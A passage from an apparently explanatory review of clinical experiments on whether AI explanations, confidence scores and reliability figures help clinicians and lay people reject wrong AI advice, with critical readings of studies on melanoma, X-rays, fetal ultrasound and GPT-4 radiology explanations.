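Samimi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) tried to provide both in *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction*. Their interface has charts and a chatbot that answers questions about a patient's risk. For each feature, it shows the range of values that most influenced the model beside the range that medical research has established. Clinicians could use this comparison, which the text in the liver study did not provide, to spot the kind of odd cut-off that drew no comment there.

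Samimi and colleagues also score faithfulness when choosing an explanation. They add random noise to the features the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the model's prediction changes. Like the deletion tests described earlier, this can create unrealistic patients, but it tests the explanation against the model rather than against a clinician's expectations.

The researchers studied 30 healthcare professionals and found that scientific evidence encouraged critical evaluation and discouraged unconditional acceptance, which they describe as calibrating trust. Calibration in the stricter sense would require trust to fall when the tool was wrong, and only an experiment with wrong advice can show that.

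Citations could strengthen misplaced trust when the display is unfaithful. If the faulty hospital model's chart wrongly puts CRP at the top, the software can cite sound research linking a high CRP to serious infection. A doctor who checked the citations would find them correct and have even less reason to suspect that the 46% came from the ambulance.

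## Whether the added trust follows the tool's accuracy

If a display helps clinicians catch a tool's mistakes, they should follow wrong advice less often with the display than without it. To test this, researchers have to include some wrong advice, compare how clinicians respond with and without the display, and report the results for right and wrong advice separately. Few experiments seem to do all three, and most of those that come close test explanations of how a tool read an image.

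### Wrong advice based on patient records

None of the experiments with risk-factor charts or decision paths described so far meets these conditions. The blood-order experiment did not report whether any advice was wrong, and the strep throat experiment used only correct predictions. The Pavia clinicians saw wrong predictions half the time, but always with explanations.

The most relevant result comes from Jacobs and colleagues' 2021 work on choosing antidepressants. Explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' treatment decisions worse, according to *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues. A risk-factor chart could cause the same harm, but one result about one kind of prescription can't show how common it is.

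The image experiments can fill only part of this gap. A radiologist can look at a highlighted region of a scan and decide whether it contains a tumour. A doctor who sees "CRP +12" can confirm that the CRP is high, but nothing in the patient's record shows whether 12 points is the right amount. Clinicians might therefore resist wrong advice about images better than wrong advice about risks. But highlighting doesn't show which feature of the region matters, so clinicians may find it more confusing than a chart of named factors.

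Some image tools name the features they found, so their explanations are closer to a list of risk factors. Others give a step-by-step argument, which resembles a decision path without the cut-offs. Results for these formats are more likely to carry over to risk-factor and decision-path displays, as are results about how people treat a tool that is more accurate than they are.

### Early experiments with images

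Jabbour and colleagues (2023) reported that explanations did not offset a biased model's effect on clinicians. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that names the features behind its diagnosis, such as grey patterns or white lines, and outlines them on the image. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of moles and melanomas, first without the tool, then with its diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and its explanation. Without the tool, their accuracy was 66.2%.

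| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the tool, all images | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the tool was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Only the rise in overall agreement was significant. For wrong diagnoses, the 95% confidence interval for the change in agreement ran from −1.2 to +10.9 percentage points. The explanations may have made clinicians noticeably worse at rejecting errors or made no difference, but they probably didn't make them much better.

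Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised trust by 17.5%. This appears to be an average of the percentage changes in individual ratings, which exaggerates the rise. If one rating doubles from 2 to 4 and another halves from 4 to 2, the changes of +100% and −50% average +25%, although the average rating is still 3. The clinicians' average rating rose by roughly 3%, from about 6.7 to just under 7.0. Their ratings varied much more with whether they agreed with the tool's diagnosis, averaging 7.6 when they did and 4.8 when they did not.

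Another experiment from 2024 compared two ways of explaining an AI's advice on chest X-rays. In it, 220 US physicians, including 132 radiologists, used a simulated AI that was right about six cases and wrong about two. They saw either boxes around the important parts of the X-ray or a comparison with a typical image of the suggested condition. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, and those who saw comparison images 85.3%. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, which was not a significant difference. Physicians who saw boxes also tended to agree with the AI after less thought, whether it was right or wrong. Nobody saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

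### When the model is better than the clinician

Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so none of them had trained to do this by eye. They judged 65 images in three stages at least a day apart, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation that matched parts of the image to parts of earlier images.

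| | Alone | With the estimate | With the estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (out of 5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Confidence in own estimate (out of 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The explanations made no significant difference to error, agreement, weight of advice or trust. Confidence rose by a tiny but statistically significant amount, which may have come from doing the task for the third time.

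Individual clinicians differed widely from these averages. With explanations, average error fell for six clinicians, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for the other four, by up to 4.6 days. The clinician whose error fell most went from agreeing with 49% of the model's estimates to agreeing with 98%. Another clinician, who reported that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", went from 97% agreement to 69%, and that clinician's average error rose by 4.4 days.

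The model's average error was 9.4 days, much smaller than the clinicians', so people's accuracy would usually rise or fall with how closely they followed it, even if they could not tell its good estimates from its bad ones.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance. They counted a response as appropriate if the clinician moved toward the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than her own first estimate, and did not move toward it otherwise. The share of appropriate responses rose from 65.8% to 69.2% with the explanations, which was not a significant change. Even a significant rise would have been hard to interpret, because a clinician who always moved toward the model would respond appropriately to every image on which it was closer, without having judged any of its estimates.

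### Skin lesions, lay people and physicians

A much larger study compared explanations for both lay people and doctors. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI was right about ten of them. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the AI's prediction and confidence score alone, or to see them with a heatmap, similar images or an explanation written by a language model. (Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives matching figures for the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.)

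| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (points) | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that raised accuracy most when the AI was right also lowered it most when the AI was wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, the text added 4.8 points to the gain from right advice and 6.5 points to the loss from wrong advice, so it would improve average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. The AI was right 83% of the time, so the text produced the largest average improvement even though it made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

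The quality of the text seemed to matter little. Three dermatologists had rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, people gained more from poorly rated text than from poorly rated heatmaps or similar images.

The 153 primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' study had a harder task, which was to type in diagnoses for photographs of skin conditions. Without the AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. The bare prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the language-model text by 17.7, but the difference between the two gains was not significant. Wrong advice barely changed accuracy with any of the displays, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient.

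That conclusion is too strong, because an accuracy of 11.5% can't fall much. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but her accuracy stays the same. To measure resistance, researchers would need to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and has an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each image correctly. She would have about a 78% chance of misdiagnosing both of the images that the AI got wrong, so she would probably count as deferential. The researchers found more deferential participants among 320 medical students than among the physicians, which could be because the students relied on the AI more or because they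 knew less.

There is better evidence that the text helped physicians judge their own answers. Their confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had the text (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08). When the AI was wrong, confidence also matched accuracy better with the text than with the other explanations. A physician who is unsure of a wrong answer may order a test or ask a colleague, which would help the patient.

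This benefit may depend on when the physician sees the AI's advice. Some participants made their own diagnosis first, while others saw the advice from the start. Showing the advice from the start increased the share of deferential physicians most among those who saw the text, by 19 percentage points. However, the order made no significant difference to final overall accuracy.

### Radiologists and three formats of advice

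Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether the format of a written explanation matters to specialists. They recruited 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short histories. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with advice from GPT-4, a language model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

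Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were the most accurate, by 12.2 percentage points over those without AI and 7.2 points over those who saw the bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues say that the argument helped radiologists recognise and correct the model's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice only partly support this:

| Format | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
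|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five, judged by its first diagnosis | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 91% to 94% | 30% |

(The ranges arise because the researchers reported cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately.)

Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses far more often with the argument than with the list, but no more often than with the bare diagnosis. The argument's advantage over the bare diagnosis seems to have come mostly from correct advice, which radiologists followed at least as often when it came with the argument. GPT-4 was also correct more often when it argued step by step (80% of patients) than when it gave a bare diagnosis (75%).

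Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways, with conflicting results. In a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the argument still had an advantage over the bare diagnosis. But the argument had no significant advantage when they looked only at patients for whom all three formats were equally right or equally wrong.

Radiologists did badly with the list when GPT-4's advice was wrong, perhaps because five named options make people think the list is complete, as Spitzer and colleagues suggest. However, GPT-4 made only four wrong diagnoses with the argument and seven at the top of its lists, so comparing these rates partly means comparing different patients. The radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, so a survey of their preferences would have missed the difference between the argument and the list.

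### Displayed confidence scores

A tool can also show the model's confidence with each prediction. If the model is wrong more often when its confidence is low, clinicians could use the score to decide when to be careful. In the last phase of Chanda and colleagues' study, clinicians could see these scores, but their average trust was almost the same for high-confidence predictions (6.95) as for low-confidence ones (6.96). Their trust in the two kinds of prediction had not differed significantly before they could see the scores either.

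*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* found a stronger response in an experiment where 28 professionals, most of them radiologists, diagnosed breast ultrasound images with a tool that was right 81% of the time. They first saw the tool's diagnosis without a confidence score, and later saw scores and outlines of suspected tumours. When the score was below 90%, their trust was 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale than without a score (p = 0.023), and they took longer to make a diagnosis.

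The abstract also reports that high scores substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance. In the results, however, trust rose by only 0.10 points, which was not significant (p = 0.169). The researchers infer over-reliance from a 1.5 percentage point drop in accuracy with high scores (p = 0.020), but they do not report whether clinicians followed more of the tool's wrong advice.

Even this drop may be a printing error. The results list a much larger fall of 8.7 points for low scores, but with a p-value of 0.675. If these figures are right, the estimate for low scores was about 30 times less precise than the one for high scores, yet for the other three outcomes the two estimates were almost equally precise. Swapping the two p-values for accuracy would make the precision match here too, and the significant fall would then be the one for low scores. That fall might simply mean that the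 tool made more mistakes when it was unsure.

### Persuasion, checking and individual differences

If explanations mainly persuade, people who see one should follow both right and wrong advice more often. The lay people judging skin lesions did this. The antidepressant result also fits this pattern, as does the finding that physicians accepted the AI's advice faster when they saw boxes on an X-ray. Xu and colleagues suggest that a fluent explanation makes people feel they understand the diagnosis, and then influences what they see in an ambiguous image.

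But persuasion can't account for all the results. The sonographers' trust and reliance did not change significantly when they saw explanations. The radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with a step-by-step argument as without one, although a merely persuasive argument should have made them follow them more often.

Explanations might help people who know enough to check them. In Chanda and colleagues' study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the imaging technique used, gained slightly more accuracy from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Those who rarely used dermoscopy lost the most accuracy. The physicians whose confidence followed their accuracy more closely also fit this idea, since they could compare the language model's text with what they knew about skin disease.

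Expertise did not always protect people. The antidepressant experiment involved clinicians, and most of the physicians who did badly with wrong advice about X-rays were radiologists. The X-ray experiment did not measure how well they would have done without advice, so some of those cases may have been hard anyway. Even if experts can check explanations of images, they could still miss a faulty model when its risk-factor chart lists sensible factors.

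Clinicians may also differ so much that the average effect is a poor guide to design. The best evidence for this is Nicolson and colleagues' study of sonographers, in which nothing measured beforehand, including age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would do better with explanations. Responses also varied in Chanda and colleagues' study, where 52 clinicians became more accurate with explanations, 34 became less accurate and 30 did not change.

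Some of this variation is probably chance. The clinicians in Chanda and colleagues' study judged only about 15 images each, so one changed answer could move someone from "no change" to "less accurate". Nicolson and colleagues had no group that saw the model's estimates a second time without explanations, so they could not measure how much clinicians would have changed anyway. Individual differences don't explain why large, randomly assigned groups responded differently to different formats.

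Even if the differences are real, developers can't choose the right display for each clinician in advance unless they can predict who will benefit. Letting clinicians switch the explanation off might help. The sonographers who found the explanations useful tended to improve, but with ten people this is weak evidence. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of prescribing in which doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not match how much the explanations influenced their decisions.

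Persuasion is the best-supported account for lay people. For clinicians, the evidence is too limited to choose between these accounts, because the experiments included few wrong predictions and several could not distinguish resisting bad advice from not knowing the answer.

### Reliability on similar patients

Clinicians can learn from experience how far to trust a tool. The doctors in Chu and colleagues' experiment apparently did so, trusting the reliable AI more than the unreliable one. But clinicians may have to see many mistakes first. A hospital could instead show them how the tool has performed on similar patients.

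For the invented patient, the display might show that 35 of 80 earlier patients with similar findings and a predicted risk near 46% had deteriorated within a week. That is 44%, so the estimate looks sound. The faulty model gave a risk of 18% for the patient with the same findings who came by car. If 34 of 80 similar patients who came by car had deteriorated, the doctor would see that 18% was far too low, even if she never learned that the model relied on ambulance arrival.

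This display depends on which patients the hospital counts as similar, not on a faithful explanation. If the hospital groups patients only by CRP, oxygen saturation and age, the ambulance and car patients will be mixed together and the fault will be harder to see. Using more features makes the groups smaller, so the tool's accuracy in each group is harder to estimate. A tool that was right for 8 of 10 similar patients could have a true accuracy from about 44% to 97%.

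*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach for clinical decision support and calls the figures localized reliability signals. The evidence comes from a controlled study of 272 participants, which appears to be the same experiment that *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail. The participants were US adults recruited online, not clinicians, and they used an AI to predict whether people earned more than $80,000 a year.

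The AI was right about 80% of the people. After ten practice questions, each participant answered 40 more and learned after each answer whether it was correct.

| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and its confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

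Only the last two groups did significantly better than participants without AI. The reliability figures were no better than ordinary confidence scores. They beat the bare prediction by 2.5 percentage points, or one question in 40, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Behzad and colleagues also examined whether participants followed the AI when it was wrong. They chose the questions so that half of the AI's mistakes came with a low confidence score and a low accuracy figure for similar people, and half came with high ones. Compared with participants who saw only the prediction, those who saw either measure were less likely to follow a mistake when the measure was low and more likely to follow it when the measure was high.

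In Behzad and colleagues' study, participants who saw the reliability figures followed the AI's confident mistakes more often than participants who saw only the prediction. They did so slightly less often than participants who saw confidence scores, but that difference was not significant. These results don't support Gurney and colleagues' claim that the figures were especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident.

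The figures could have been more informative. Behzad and colleagues produced them by training a decision tree to recognise when the AI would be wrong, and treating everyone who reached the same end point of the tree as similar. The tree told right predictions from wrong ones only 66% of the time. The researchers considered showing participants their path through this tree, which would have been a decision-path display of the AI's weaknesses, but decided it might overwhelm them.

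They also trained the tree on the same records as the AI, which was correct on 90% of those records but only 80% of new ones. A hospital would need to calculate the displayed figures from patients the AI had not been trained on, or they would make the AI look more reliable than it is.
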